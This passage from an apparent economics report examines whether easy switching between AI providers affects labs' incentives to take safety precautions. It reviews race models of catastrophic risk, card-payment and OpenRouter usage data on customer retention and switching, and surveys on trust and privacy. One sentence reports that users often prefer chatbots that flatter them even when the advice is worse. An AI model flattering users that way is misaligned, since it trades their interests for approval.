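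*Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) contains an argument that liability could deter even a release that risks human extinction, although a firm can't pay more than it owns and no court may be left to make it pay. The same flaw could cause either a survivable accident or an unsurvivable one, and the firm can't reliably tell beforehand which it will get. A firm that holds back a system for fear of being sued over a survivable accident also avoids the unsurvivable one. This works only if the firm takes the survivable accident seriously and expects to lose the lawsuit.

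### Races for a single prize

The same paper describes a "suicide region", a set of conditions in which firms deploy AI as fast as they can even though they expect to end up worse off. The conditions include a large prize for the winner and little for anyone who comes later. Customers play little part in models of this kind.

This line of work goes back to *Racing to the Precipice*, a 2016 paper by Stuart Armstrong, Nick Bostrom and Carl Shulman. *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (2021) builds on its set-up. In this set-up, each firm has some level of capability and can improve its chance of winning the race by taking fewer safety precautions, since these slow it down. This encourages its rivals to do the same, and a winner that took too few precautions may cause a disaster.

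How much risk firms take depends on what the original paper calls *enmity*, a number e between 0 and 1. A firm values its own safe victory at 1 and a rival's safe victory at 1 − e. If e is 0, the firm values both equally and has no reason to take risks. If e is 1, losing to a careful rival is as bad as a disaster. *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* mentions a weak first-mover advantage as one reason firms might prefer a rival's victory to a disaster. Low switching costs would weaken that advantage, because customers could still move to the loser's product later.

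Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn (2026), in *The AGI Race and Existential Risk*, study how the number of firms affects the race to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), AI that matches or exceeds people across a wide range of mental tasks. In their model, firms divide limited resources between speed and safety. When the same total resources are spread over more firms, the firms devote a larger share to speed, and AGI arrives sooner and is more dangerous.

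Beyond a critical market size, the firms in this model race even though they expect AGI to do them more harm than good. A firm that dropped out would still suffer from a catastrophe that a rival caused, as Dziuda explains to UChicago News, so it may as well try to win. Extra resources always speed up AGI. In markets with few firms, more computing power can also make AGI safer because firms spend some of it on safety, but beyond the critical size, extra resources make AGI more dangerous.

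This result suggests that switching costs could affect safety indirectly, by changing the number of companies in the race. Easy switching could raise that number by helping small newcomers win customers and survive, or lower it by reducing profits until only two or three companies can afford to compete. The model does not show which would happen.

In *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (2026), Drew Fudenberg and Andrew Koh model two firms that choose their speed at every moment while safety research advances at a steady pace. At intermediate levels of danger, racing at full speed and pacing are both equilibria. In pacing, evenly matched firms pause to let safety research catch up. Which one occurs depends on what the firms expect of each other, as in the middle range of Choi and colleagues' model. Firms may still race even when safety research advances almost as fast as AI can.

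### A race with numbers

Gan (2026), in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, models a race between three labs from AI that automates machine-learning engineering to AI that surpasses human scientists in every field. Gan assumes that at full speed this takes 18 months and carries a 75% probability of catastrophe, taking both figures from a scenario by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. In the model, a common rule that sets every lab's research effort to maximise their joint payoff would lengthen the race to 69 months and reduce the probability of catastrophe to 6%.

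The gap comes from how much safety a lab demands in return for a month of delay. Under the common rule, a month's delay is worthwhile if it lowers the accumulated risk by at least 0.25 percentage points, which only has to make up for receiving the profits later. A racing lab demands

N·r + κ(N − 1)π = 3 × 0.25% + 0.075 × 2 × 0.5 ≈ 8.3%.

r is the monthly discount rate and N is the number of labs. N multiplies r because each lab counts only a third of the danger its own speed adds. The second term represents the fear of losing the prize, where π is the part of the industry's final value that goes only to the winner and κ measures how much a head start helps. With κ = 0.075, a one-year lead multiplies a lab's odds against a rival by 2.5. Racing labs therefore reject delays that would remove up to 33 times as much risk as the common rule requires.

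In Gan, κ is moderate in a market where arriving first helps but doesn't settle who leads, "for example because customers can switch to a later model". The results for other values of κ therefore give a rough idea of what effects easier or harder switching might have.

| Value of a head start | Effect of a one-year lead on the odds against a rival | Months taken | Probability of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|
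| None (κ = 0) | No effect | 55 | 12% |
| Half the baseline | × 1.6 | 29.4 | 49% |
| Baseline | × 2.5 | 18 | 75% |
| Double the baseline | × 6 | 14.6 | 81% |

Easier switching might also make winning less valuable, because customers can leave the leader. Cutting the winner's share of the industry's value from a half to a quarter has about the same effect as halving κ and results in a 49% probability of catastrophe.

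These numbers depend heavily on assumptions. Nobody has measured κ. Gan chose the value that makes racing labs devote half of their computing power to research, so the model can't provide independent evidence that the contest for customers drives the race. The contest also matters less if AI is less dangerous. With a 25% probability of catastrophe at full speed, removing the contest closes 69% of the gap between racing and the common rule, compared with 91% in the baseline. If each lab first has to take into account all the danger it creates, removing the contest closes only 20% of the gap in the milder case and 39% in the baseline. In all of these cases, labs still go slower when a head start is worth less.

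Gan's results on the number of labs mostly agree with those of Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues. In Gan's model, the probability of catastrophe is 53% with two racing labs, 75% with three and 81% with four. The two models differ more on what a single careful company can achieve. Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues expect rivals to slow down in response to a credible slowdown. In Gan's model, when one lab cuts its research almost to nothing, the others reduce theirs only from 50% to 35% of their computing power. The probability of catastrophe falls to 57%, a reduction about a quarter as large as the common rule would achieve.

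In Gan's model, labs normally use 5% of their computing power for safety. Forcing all of them to use 25% lowers the probability of catastrophe from 75% to 54%. The reduction would be larger if the labs did not respond by racing faster.

### Customers who leave and come back

Easy switching seemed likely to raise Dafoe's measure of competitive pressure, which is how much a slight increase in investment improves a developer's chance of winning. Gan's κ is closely related to that measure, but easy switching lowers κ. The results differ because customers who can switch easily are easier to win today but harder to keep until next year, and the race models count only lasting gains. Gan's model excludes customer revenue from the labs' payoff.

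A calculation with invented numbers shows what this omission can hide. A firm has 100 customers, who each bring in $1 of profit per quarter. A rival releases a better model, which the firm can match only after one more quarter of testing. The calculation covers that quarter and the next ten, without discounting.

If customers are locked in, perhaps five leave and never return. The delay costs $5 in the first quarter and $50 later, for a total of $55. If switching is easy, perhaps 40 leave, but 38 of them come back once the firm has caught up. The delay then costs $40 in the first quarter and $20 later, for a total of $60. The totals are close, even though eight times as many customers leave when switching is easy, because most of them return. If only 30 of the 40 returned, the delay would cost $140, and easy switching would put the firm under far more pressure to skip the tests.

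New customers reverse this result. Suppose that 50 people buy their first subscription during that quarter and all choose the rival, when half would have chosen the firm if it had released on time. If they are locked in, the firm loses the profit on 25 customers for all 11 quarters, or $275. If they can move freely and half switch to the firm once it has caught up, it loses $25. With the earlier sums added, the delay costs the firm $330 with lock-in and $85 with easy switching.

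Lock-in should therefore push companies to rush while a market is growing quickly and most customers are still choosing their first provider, as in the model by Choi and colleagues. Easy switching becomes the greater danger in a mature market if customers leave after a rival's launch and don't return. Managers may also react when the 40 leave, before finding out that 38 will come back. Determining which situation AI companies are in would require records of how many customers leave after rival launches, how many return, and how much of each company's growth comes from first-time buyers.

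The table below lists what each model implies if switching becomes easier. "Inference" marks a conclusion that the researchers do not draw themselves.

| Model | If switching becomes easier | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Choi and colleagues | k falls, so early release becomes less likely and waiting for the rival more likely | They name switching costs as a source of k and show that a lower k weakens the rush; applying this to easier switching is an inference |
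| Tsoy | Fees fall and safety investment stays the same, until providers earn too little to stay in the market | Stated for the version with several providers; the gradual path to exit is an inference |
| *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* | Losing the race hurts less, so firms take more precautions | Inference |
| *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* | Latecomers can earn more, so firms have less reason to deploy at an expected loss | Inference |
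| Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues | More danger if additional firms survive, less if fewer do | Inference |
| *Cooperating against Catastrophe* | No clear prediction | Inference |
| Gan | A head start is worth less, so labs slow down and the risk falls | Gan gives switching as a reason why κ is moderate; treating a lower κ as easier switching is an inference |

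## Payment, usage and contract records of how easily customers switch

Card payments, emailed receipts and usage logs partly show how many customers leave after a rival's launch and how many are still choosing their first provider. Many people stay with a provider they could leave in minutes, and many of those who leave may stop paying for AI rather than switch to another provider.

None of these records measures safety. A card statement shows the date and amount of each payment, so a subscriber who cancels because a chatbot leaked her private messages looks the same as one who cancels because she has finished her thesis.

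### Paying consumers

*Competition in Generative AI* (Egan, Russel and colleagues, 2026) uses by far the largest set of payment records, covering 114 billion credit and debit card transactions by 174 million US consumers from January 2021 to April 2026. The researchers searched these for payments to OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and xAI, the company behind the chatbot Grok. Because people often have several cards, the main analysis keeps only months in which a consumer made at least 20 transactions. *Paid AI customers switch providers as new models appear* (Nordqvist, 2026) reports that this leaves 82 million consumers. One of the four researchers is a paid consultant to Fiserv, the payments company that supplied the data, but he says Fiserv did not direct the study.

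In April 2026, 2.9% of these consumers paid for at least one of the four providers, with 2.4% paying for OpenAI and 0.5% for Anthropic. People who earned more than $200,000 a year were 1.7 times as likely to pay as those who earned less than $50,000. Nearly all subscribers had basic plans that cost $30 a month or less. The figures leave out free users and employees with company accounts, but consumer subscriptions brought in about 60% of OpenAI's revenue and about 20% of Anthropic's at the beginning of 2026.

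Annual retention ranged from 20% to 45%. Faisal's *Harvard Study* (2026) gives most of the detail for first-time subscribers, and *哈佛研究* (2026), from the Chinese news site 凤凰网, gives the yearly figure for xAI.

| Still paying after | 1 month | 3 months | 6 months | 12 months |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 77% | 65% | 55% | 45% |
| xAI | about 65% | about 50% | about 40% | about 33% |
| Anthropic | about 65% | about 50% | about 40% | about 30% |
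| Google | – | – | – | about 20% |
| Netflix and Spotify | – | – | – | about 70% |

(凤凰网 puts Google at 25%, but Google was the lowest of the four and the researchers' own range starts at 20%.)

Most subscribers who leave do so early. Almost a quarter of new OpenAI subscribers leave within a month, but about 82% (45 out of 55) of those who stay six months are still subscribed six months later. The low one-year retention rate therefore combines people who try a subscription briefly with a settled group that loses about 3% of its members a month.

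This helps to explain some apparently conflicting evidence. YipitData's *ChatGPT Subscribers Paying for Claude Had Lower Retention* draws on a US panel of people who share their emailed receipts. Of 40,857 panelists who paid for ChatGPT but not Claude at the end of December 2025, 80.4% still paid for ChatGPT six months later. That is well above 55%, presumably because most of these people had got past their first month, and it is close to the 82% for settled subscribers in the card data. CBS News' *Here's who is spending money on AI subscriptions* reports, citing PNC Bank data, that subscriptions are "getting stickier" and last seven months on average. Joining the points in the table with straight lines also gives about seven paid months in the first twelve for a new OpenAI subscriber, so the two sources may describe much the same behaviour.

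The retention estimates still conflict. *State of Consumer AI 2025* (2025), from the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz (a16z), gives 12-month retention of 68% for ChatGPT's paid users and 57% for Gemini's, apparently also from YipitData. YipitData can miss departures because it counts some direct subscribers as active for up to 400 days unless it sees a cancellation. Card data can wrongly show a departure when a subscriber switches to paying through Apple's or Google's app store. The true figures probably lie between the two sets of estimates. Netflix and Spotify subscribers can also change how they pay, so such switches are unlikely to explain the whole retention gap between AI and streaming.

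The reputation argument depends on these rates. In the invented example with a $10 margin and $2 of safety spending, a firm needed to keep about 90% of its customers each year for their future business to justify the spending. At 45%, skipping safety put only 33 cents per customer at risk. Even if every subscriber were as likely to stay as those who have already been with OpenAI for six months, who would stay at a rate of about 67% a year, the amount at risk would be only 73 cents. The dollar amounts don't apply to real companies, but high turnover does reduce what each subscriber is worth. A company that keeps 45% of its subscribers also has to replace more than half of them every year to stay the same size, so it has good reason to care what people who haven't subscribed yet read about it.

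### People who leave without switching

Low retention doesn't prove that switching costs are low. A person who cancels ChatGPT Plus can go back to the free version of ChatGPT, the closest substitute, without moving to another provider. She may also get an account from her employer. The Information reports that Google began including Gemini by default in its office software for companies, and that Microsoft gives business users some features of its Copilot chatbot for free. Either offer could make a separate subscription seem unnecessary.

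Records from other subscriptions show that many customers who leave a service don't switch to a paid rival. In YipitData's receipts, 86.9% of established subscribers who left Spotify in early 2026 had no paid subscription to any of four named rivals. Of 1,669 people who let the privacy service ExpressVPN lapse in 2025, 76% bought no VPN in the next 12 months, 14.7% came back and 9.3% paid a rival. Counting these departures as switches would overstate competition between music services or VPNs several times over.

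Long subscriptions can mislead too, since some customers may merely have forgotten about the monthly charge.

The clearest evidence of how customers actually choose between rival AI products comes from the 2,439 YipitData panelists who paid for both ChatGPT and Claude in December 2025. Six months later, 24.7% paid only for Claude and 5.0% only for ChatGPT. ChatGPT retained 72.5% of the group, which implies that about two-thirds still paid for both and only about 3% for neither. Those who dropped a service therefore nearly always kept the other. These panelists were only about 6% of the ChatGPT subscribers that YipitData followed, and switching was unusually easy for them because they had already set up and learned a second chatbot.

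Observers disagree about how common such double subscriptions will remain. In *Harvard finds just 2.9% of Americans pay for AI* (Lisa, 2026), the attorney Jonathan Gropper compares advanced users to a mechanic who owns several kinds of screwdriver. Egan and colleagues found that using more than one provider is common but has declined as the providers' capabilities have expanded. Users have less reason to pay for two chatbots when each can do almost everything. Grok may be an exception, since 52.7% of SuperGrok subscribers also pay for another AI service that YipitData tracks.

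### After a rival's release

Egan and colleagues also found that switching rises around major model releases. According to 凤凰网, when OpenAI or Anthropic releases a stronger model, the share of users who renew or switch to it from another provider rises by about 25% that month and 23% the next.

This increase is presumably proportional, so its importance depends on how many people switch in an ordinary month. Suppose that 2 in every 100 subscribers to rival services normally move to OpenAI each month. A release would raise that to 2.5 in the first month and about 2.46 in the second, so the rivals would lose only about one extra subscriber per hundred over the two months. The 2% rate is hypothetical, and a few major releases may have moved many more people than the average.

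The release of Claude 4.6 may have drawn buyers to Anthropic. Faisal reports that Anthropic's share of buyers tripled between January and April 2026, after the release. However, Anthropic's public dispute with the Pentagon fell in the same months and may explain part of the increase.

Free users have no subscription to cancel when they switch AI apps. *Three Bets on AIs Future* (2026) tracked worldwide use of AI phone apps from May 2023 to December 2025. According to Robert H. Smith School of Business (2026), where some of the researchers work, every major release in the last two years of that period enlarged the whole market, and there was little sign that one model's gains came from another's users. Part of the reason may be that the apps reach different people. In December 2025, 87.4% of Gemini's app users had Android phones, many of them in countries such as India, while Claude's users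 were concentrated in high-income markets, especially the United States.

User totals like these can't establish how easily customers switch, because they don't track individuals. If a million people leave ChatGPT for Gemini in the same month that a million others start using ChatGPT, ChatGPT's total stays the same. A free user can also install a second app and gradually use the first one less, while still being counted as a user of both.

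### A model of what subscribers want

To predict what people would do at other prices, Egan and colleagues estimated a structural model, which describes each consumer's choice with a few unknown quantities and finds the values that best fit the data. It builds on a 2007 method by the economist Matthew Gentzkow for products that people may buy together. In its simplest form, a consumer who values one service at U₁ and another at U₂ values having both at

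U₁ + U₂ + Γ.

If Γ is positive, each service makes the other more useful. If Γ is negative, the services are substitutes, and the second adds less value than it would alone.

A person may pay for both ChatGPT and Claude because the two work well together or because she is enthusiastic about AI in general, and it is hard to tell which. Egan and colleagues had records of the same people over several years, which helped them separate these explanations. They found that general enthusiasm was very important and that preferences for a particular provider were weak by comparison. 凤凰网 reports that the correlation between people's taste for OpenAI's products and their taste for Anthropic's was 0.89. The services have also become closer substitutes over time.

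A hypothetical subscriber values ChatGPT at $30 a month and Claude at $29, and each costs $20. Γ is −$25, so adding Claude to ChatGPT would be worth only $4 to her, and she pays for ChatGPT alone. If a new version of Claude is worth $2 more to her, Claude becomes the better deal by $1 a month. She will switch unless the trouble of moving outweighs that gain, but a subscriber strongly attached to ChatGPT would stay.

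In payment data, reluctance to switch is hard to distinguish from liking the current provider. The researchers found weak provider preferences, which suggests that neither the reluctance nor the liking is very strong among paying consumers. This finding is better evidence of low switching costs than the retention rates are.

The estimated price elasticity is about −4.6, so a provider that raised its price by 10% would lose about 46% of its paying customers. Some would go to a rival, but others would move to a free plan or stop using AI. The estimate also depends on the model's assumptions, probably more than usual, because most subscribers pay about the same price and prices have rarely changed.

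If the elasticity is right, a company that sells one product and sets its price to maximise current profit earns a margin of only 1/4.6, or about 22% of the price, which is $4.35 on a $20 subscription. Axios' *The AI spending flip* (2026) reported that OpenAI was losing money on consumers in early 2026 because it subsidised their usage. In the reputation models, a firm takes care because it has future profit to lose. For consumer chatbots, that profit would have to come from cheaper computing, advertising or later price rises, which customers resist.

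In this model, the one way for a provider to gain market power is to offer quality that rivals can't match, because consumers care a lot about quality. That rewards spending on whatever subscribers perceive as quality, but payment data can't show whether that includes safety. The most capable models had so far stayed close to one another. The data end in April 2026, before the GPT-6 models, so a large lead since then would not show up.

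### Developers

Developers who use a model router can change models with almost no technical effort. In *Demand for LLMs*, Fradkin (2025) tracked the daily use of 249 models on OpenRouter from January to April 2025 and examined three releases in that period. When Anthropic released Claude 3.7 Sonnet, use of its predecessor, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, fell immediately, but use of the main rival models didn't visibly change. Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash quickly overtook all the models Fradkin compared it with, again without an obvious drop in their use. Gemini 2.5 Pro also gained users quickly, though in a free version that limited each developer's use.

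On this evidence, a company's newest model mostly takes use from its own previous one or attracts new use. If so, a lab that spent a few more weeks on testing after a rival's launch would lose little of its existing business.

There are two reasons to be careful with that conclusion. OpenRouter's traffic grew from about 50 billion to over 250 billion tokens a day in those three months, and in a market growing that fast, a model can lose customers to a rival while its total use stays level. Fradkin's method also assumes that a release doesn't bring people to OpenRouter from elsewhere. A free Gemini model could easily do that, and some of the apparent new demand would then come from people who were already using AI models on other services.

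Fradkin also found substantial multihoming. Users of the coding tools Cline and Roo Code, for example, used a mix of Claude, Gemini, DeepSeek and other models, and two popular chat apps showed similar variety. But an app pools the requests of many people. If half of them always choose Claude and the other half always choose Gemini, the app appears to use both even though none of its users switches.

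*The Emerging Market for Intelligence* (Demirer, Fradkin and colleagues, 2025) is a larger study that replaces this preliminary one and adds records of individual firms from Azure, Microsoft's cloud service. The share of firms that used more than one model in a given month rose from about 25% in mid-2023 to 50% in mid-2025, but most of these firms sent more than 90% of their traffic to a single model. Demirer and colleagues think firms are mostly trying out alternatives rather than keeping several models for different tasks.

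The Azure records can understate or overstate how many firms use models from more than one company. Azure didn't offer Anthropic's models during the study, so a firm that ran Claude on Amazon's cloud and an OpenAI model on Azure would appear to use only one model. A firm that used two OpenAI models would count as a user of several models, although it depended on one company.

The top model on OpenRouter usually holds its place for only a few months. The ten most popular models in late 2025 had 20% of the market four months earlier, and none of them existed ten months earlier. Some of this turnover comes from customers moving to the same company's next version, as with Claude Sonnet. But the leading company also changed, with Anthropic, Google and xAI each holding first place at some point in 2025.

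All of this evidence comes from OpenRouter's users, who chose a service designed to make switching easy. Most of them pay a 5.5% fee on their credits for it. The data includes few companies that have signed a large contract with one provider, since they have little use for a router, and few people who use the ChatGPT app. Rapid turnover on OpenRouter is therefore weak evidence about other customers, but loyalty there is more informative because those users stay even though leaving is especially easy.

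For *State of AI*, Aubakirova, Atallah and colleagues (2025), who work at OpenRouter and Andreessen Horowitz, studied metadata on more than 100 trillion tokens. They found that some models have an early group of users who stay active much longer than those who arrive later. They call this the "Glass Slipper" effect, after Cinderella, because a new model fits a need that no earlier model met, and users with that need stay with it.

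If this explanation is right, being first with a new capability brings lasting customers even when switching costs are close to zero. That would be a source of the first-mover advantage k in Choi and colleagues' model, and an incentive to release early that easier switching can't remove. Another possible explanation is that the people who try a model in its first weeks are more committed developers than those who come later. The same study also gives reasons to doubt that an early lead is secure. Among open-weight models, DeepSeek's two main models accounted for over half of usage in late 2024, but by late 2025 no single model had more than a quarter. New models from Moonshot and MiniMax won large shares within weeks or months.

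### Why developers pay ten times as much

Demirer and colleagues found that open models cost about 90% less than closed models of the same measured intelligence. Yet open models consistently handled less than 30% of the tokens on OpenRouter. Aubakirova and colleagues put their share slightly higher, at about a third by late 2025. The continued use of closed models suggests that customers can't switch freely or that they care about more than price and benchmark scores.

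Suppose that open models handle 30% of tokens and that a closed token costs ten times as much as an open one. Open models then receive 4% of the spending, and moving everything to them would cut the total bill by 86%. Real savings would be smaller, because some tasks need a closed model with no open equivalent. Such tasks can't fully explain why customers still pay for closed models, however, since most use on both OpenRouter and Azure goes to models well below the highest intelligence available.

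Developers also sometimes use one closed model more than another that is cheaper and scores higher on a benchmark. In spring 2025, Claude 3.7 Sonnet cost $3 per million input tokens and Gemini 2.5 Pro cost $1.25. On a coding test covering several programming languages, Claude solved 60.4% of the problems without its extended reasoning, and Gemini solved 72.9%. Developers still used Claude more. Fradkin suggests that Claude may have been better for coding in ways the benchmarks missed, or that its brand or its fit with particular coding tools kept people from leaving.

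Some evidence suggests that models really do differ in quality. No single model leads in every kind of use, and models with similar benchmark scores lead in different tasks. Programmers choose models close to the frontier, while people who want translation or role-play mostly use weaker ones. Passive customers would probably not divide so clearly by task.

Inertia also seems to limit switching. Several hosting companies often offer the same open model at different prices, and Demirer and colleagues measured how demand responds when those prices change from day to day. The elasticity was just above one, so a host that raised its price by 10% lost only a little more than 10% of its traffic. Differences in answer quality can't explain this, because the model is identical at every host. Speed and uptime do vary, but if buyers were paying close attention, a 10% price difference should shift far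 more traffic. They may respond more over several months, which this method doesn't capture.

This elasticity measures how price affects the number of tokens developers buy from a host in the short run, while the −4.6 for consumers is a model's prediction of how price affects whether people keep a subscription. The two aren't comparable, so they don't show that consumers are more sensitive to price than professional programmers.

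Which explanation is right affects a company's incentive to invest in safety, because a failure that destroys trust costs the company only the revenue that depended on trust. Charging ten times the price doesn't mean earning ten times the profit, since developers of closed models have to recover their training costs.

### Companies

Few contracts between AI providers and companies are public, so most evidence on business customers comes from payment records. Ramp, which issues corporate cards, can see which AI services its clients buy. *The Great AI Switching*, a dashboard based on Ramp's data, shows that the share of first-time buyers who chose OpenAI fell from 82% to 32% between March 2024 and February 2026, while Anthropic's share rose from 13% to 65%.

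The dashboard also shows the share of each provider's customers who had used another provider first. That share fell from 78% to 34% for Anthropic and rose from 2% to 20% for OpenAI. So by February 2026, about two-thirds of Anthropic's business customers in these data had started with Anthropic. The remaining third includes companies that still pay their earlier provider.

The incentive to rush depends partly on how many customers are choosing their first provider. In the invented comparison of a one-quarter delay, lock-in was the greater danger when many customers were doing so, because those who went to the rival stayed there. Many business customers seem to have been choosing their first provider until at least early 2026. The same may be true of US consumers, since about 97% of them were not paying for any of the four main providers in April 2026, although some had subscribed before and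 cancelled. Among businesses, there may soon be fewer first-time buyers. Axios' *Anthropic subscription surge cuts into OpenAI's lead* (2026) reports that nearly 47% of businesses in Ramp's data paid for AI in January 2026, up from less than 7% in 2023. Ramp's clients are more eager to adopt new technology than most businesses, so there are probably more first-time buyers left among other businesses.

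Menlo Ventures, a venture capital firm that has invested in Anthropic, estimates that Anthropic's share of companies' spending on language model APIs rose from 24% to 40% while OpenAI's fell from 50% to 27%, according to Axios. Shares can change this much without any customer leaving, if new spending goes mainly to one provider. Still, several executives of Fortune 500 companies told Axios in March 2026 that they didn't want to commit to a single model yet because the technology was changing so fast, a choice that makes their companies harder to lock in.

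Narayanan and Kapur expect AI labs to overcome this resistance in stages, first selling a product with its own tools and settings, then an agent that learns how the customer's company works. A rival's slightly better model would then give customers little reason to switch.

The payment records can neither confirm nor refute this forecast. Ramp's series ends in February 2026, four months before Anthropic released Claude Tag, the product that Narayanan and Kapur use as their main example. A business that pays monthly by card can also leave more easily than one with a multi-year contract, so card data probably understate lock-in among large companies. Retention in ordinary business software gives an idea of what the labs could hope for. Lisa cites a survey in which the median supplier kept 91% of its existing customers' yearly revenue, before counting any extra sales to them. That figure is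 a share of revenue, not of customers, and some of those customers surely stayed because they were satisfied rather than locked in.

Stored knowledge may also make it harder for consumers to switch. The import tools from Anthropic and Google can copy the information a chatbot has stored about its user, but not a live connection to other services. In January 2026, Google began rolling out Personal Intelligence, which connects Gemini to a person's Gmail, Google Photos, YouTube and search history. A user who moves to Claude can bring a summary of what Gemini had stored, but the summary won't include information from later emails, which Gemini could have used. Google still had the lowest retention of the four providers in the card data, but those data end only a few months after the feature appeared.

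### From least to most locked in

The ranking below runs from customers who would lose the least by switching to those who would lose the most. It does not show how often they switch. The evidence is weaker towards the bottom, where the least data is public.

| Customer group | What moving requires | What the records show |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Developers who use a router for simple requests | A new model name and a few tests | Frequent changes of leader, but some loyal early users and a slow response to prices |
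| 2. Free chatbot users | Another account; perhaps a copy of saved memory | Little visible loss to rivals after releases, though the totals could hide it |
| 3. Paying consumers | The same, plus a cancelled subscription | Low retention, weak preference for any provider and somewhat more switching after releases |
| 4. Small businesses that pay by card | New accounts for staff, some retraining | A rapid shift among first-time buyers; a growing minority of OpenAI's customers came from rivals |
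| 5. Companies with software tuned to one model | Rewritten prompts, new tests, changes to connected tools | Most firms on Azure concentrate on one model; large shifts in API spending |
| 6. Companies with embedded agents and long contracts | All of that, plus lost knowledge and perhaps payments still owed | Almost no direct evidence; the position rests on reasoning about costs |

The first three groups are similar in how easily they can switch, and individuals differ more than the groups do. A free user with two years of personal conversations in ChatGPT may find it harder to leave than a subscriber who signed up last month to finish one project.

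## Surveys and choice experiments on safety and trust

Researchers can't tell from payment records why a customer left or what would have made her stay, so some have asked people how they choose an AI product, and others have had them choose between products that differ in known ways. In these studies, users value privacy and accuracy when given the facts about them, but they seldom have those facts when they choose. They also often prefer a chatbot that flatters them, even when its advice is worse for them.

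### What users look for

For *Understanding U.S. Users' Security and Privacy Transparency Needs for Consumer-Facing Generative AI*, Cao, Dong and colleagues (2026) interviewed 21 American users, recruited without any mention of security or privacy. Participants could give several reasons for choosing an AI tool, and 14 named its popularity, 12 how well it fit their needs, and 7 its price. Seven brought up security or privacy before the interviewers did. The main reason people kept using a tool was the quality of its answers, which 12 mentioned.

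Ten of the 14 participants who mentioned popularity took it as a sign of stronger protection, and one reasoned that any problem with a service as big as ChatGPT would affect everybody else too. If many customers think this way, they will trust the largest provider's security whether or not it is good, and a smaller rival that spends more on security will gain little. Easy switching wouldn't correct this, because customers would see no reason to move.

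Users also have little other information to rely on. Ten participants said that usable information about security and privacy wasn't readily available when they were choosing. Fifteen had consulted the companies' own documents, but 13 of them only skimmed the text and the other two had an AI tool summarise it. Eight doubted that such information was credible. One had looked through the privacy settings of ChatGPT and Copilot and doubted that they worked as described. In the reputation models, customers eventually discover that a firm has cheated them, but these users couldn't check even after choosing a product.

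Three participants had used a tool less, or stopped using it, because of such doubts. One of them learned that other people's ChatGPT conversations had appeared in Google searches, so she stopped logging in and asked only generic questions. A count of ChatGPT's users might still include her.

Twenty-one interviews can't establish how common these views are. Tolsdorf, Luo and colleagues (2025) surveyed 123 US users for *Safety Perceptions of Generative AI Conversational Agents* and found that the most frequent users saw the least risk in chatbots. This may be because experience reassures people or because worried people stay away. Either way, a company that listens mainly to its heaviest users will hear less concern about safety than there is among the public.

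### Trusted but not chosen

The best evidence on trust comes from *Platform Choice, Trust, and Privacy in the Consumer AI Assistant Market* (Zou, 2026). Zou, who works at the firm Profound, surveyed 1,999 US users of AI assistants in June 2026 and weighted the answers to match US AI users by age and education. ChatGPT was the main assistant for 58% of respondents, Gemini for 25% and Claude for 7%.

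Trust followed a different order. Among people who had used both products, 59% trusted Claude more than ChatGPT and 66% trusted it more than Gemini. Most of them still used something else as their main assistant. Of the 592 people who compared Claude with ChatGPT, about 350 trusted Claude more. Only about 140 people in the whole sample used Claude as their main assistant, so at least 200 of those 350, or 60%, mainly used another product. They had already tried Claude, so unfamiliarity can't explain this.

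Claude's share also varied widely by task. It was the main assistant for a third of coding work but 7% overall. Skill at a particular task seems to matter more than trust. If trust decided the choice, Claude's share should be highest where people disclose the most, such as in personal conversations.

It is also unclear what people mean when they rank a provider as trustworthy. Of those who used Claude, 76% placed it among their three most trusted providers, compared with 41% of those who had only heard of it. Zou argues that Claude earns trust through use, but acknowledges that people who already trusted it may have been more likely to try it. Trust that grows with use may mostly reflect reliability, since users rarely learn how well a company guards their data or tests its models.

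### How a choice experiment puts a price on a feature

Choice experiments make people give something up for privacy, usually money, because saying that privacy is important doesn't show what they would give up for it.

*Women’s Preferences and Willingness to Pay for AI Chatbots in Women’s Health* (2025) provides a simple example. The researchers asked 957 female patients at a hospital in Hebei, China, to choose repeatedly between two imaginary health chatbots, or neither. The chatbots differed in accuracy, clarity, practical usefulness, topics, data collection and monthly price. From the choices, the researchers estimated how much each feature added to a chatbot's appeal, which economists call utility. Full accuracy added 0.940 compared with the baseline, which was presumably 60% accuracy, the lowest level on offer. Each yuan of monthly price took away 0.095. Dividing one by the other gives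 the value of full accuracy:

0.940 / 0.095 ≈ 9.9 yuan, or about $1.40 a month.

The same numbers predict how people would choose. In the conditional logit, the standard model for such data, the probability of choosing chatbot A over chatbot B is

1 / (1 + e^−(V_A − V_B)),

where V is the total utility of a chatbot's features, including its price. Suppose that two chatbots differ only in accuracy and price.

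| Extra monthly price of the fully accurate chatbot | Difference in utility | Share who choose it |
|---|---|---|
| 0 yuan | 0.94 | 72% |
| 5 yuan | 0.47 | 61% |
| 9.9 yuan | 0 | 50% |
| 15 yuan | −0.49 | 38% |

The money value of a feature is the extra price at which people are evenly split between choosing the product with it and the product without it. Many people would pay more than that, and many wouldn't pay even half.

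The women valued answers that were very easy to understand at 9.6 yuan, almost as much as fully accurate ones. In a real market, customers can tell at once whether an answer is clear but often can't tell whether it is true, so a company that made its answers clearer but less accurate might lose few customers. Whether the chatbot collected background information had no significant effect. The survey covered only one hospital and ended in February 2023, when few patients can have had much experience with modern chatbots.

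Zou used the same method to measure how much people value privacy. Each respondent chose six times between two imaginary AI plans, with the option of choosing neither. The plans differed in price, in whether people reviewed the conversations, in whether the company trained its models on them, and in whether answers contained sponsored content.

| Guarantee | Value per month | Share of choices in which it was the main reason |
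|---|---|---|
| No human review of conversations | $11.20 | 29% |
| No sponsored answers | $6.46 | 16% |
| No training on conversations | $2.97 | 16% |
| Lower price | – | 38% |

Respondents valued avoiding human review at more than half the price of a typical $20 subscription. The value rose from $9.45 for tasks they didn't consider sensitive to $15.24 for highly sensitive ones. A provider that could credibly promise no human review might win customers or charge more.

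People would probably pay less than these amounts, because nobody spent real money in the experiment and the descriptions drew attention to facts that customers usually overlook. Zou treats the amounts as measures of relative importance. The plans didn't differ in how well the AI worked, so the experiment can't show whether anyone would accept a weaker model for more privacy.

The most valuable guarantee, that no human will review conversations, may also make other people less safe. Cao and colleagues note that some staff read conversations for safety. If a provider ended human review to please its customers, it might miss someone using its model to plan a fraud. Customers might accept review limited to suspected misuse, but Zou's experiment didn't offer that option.

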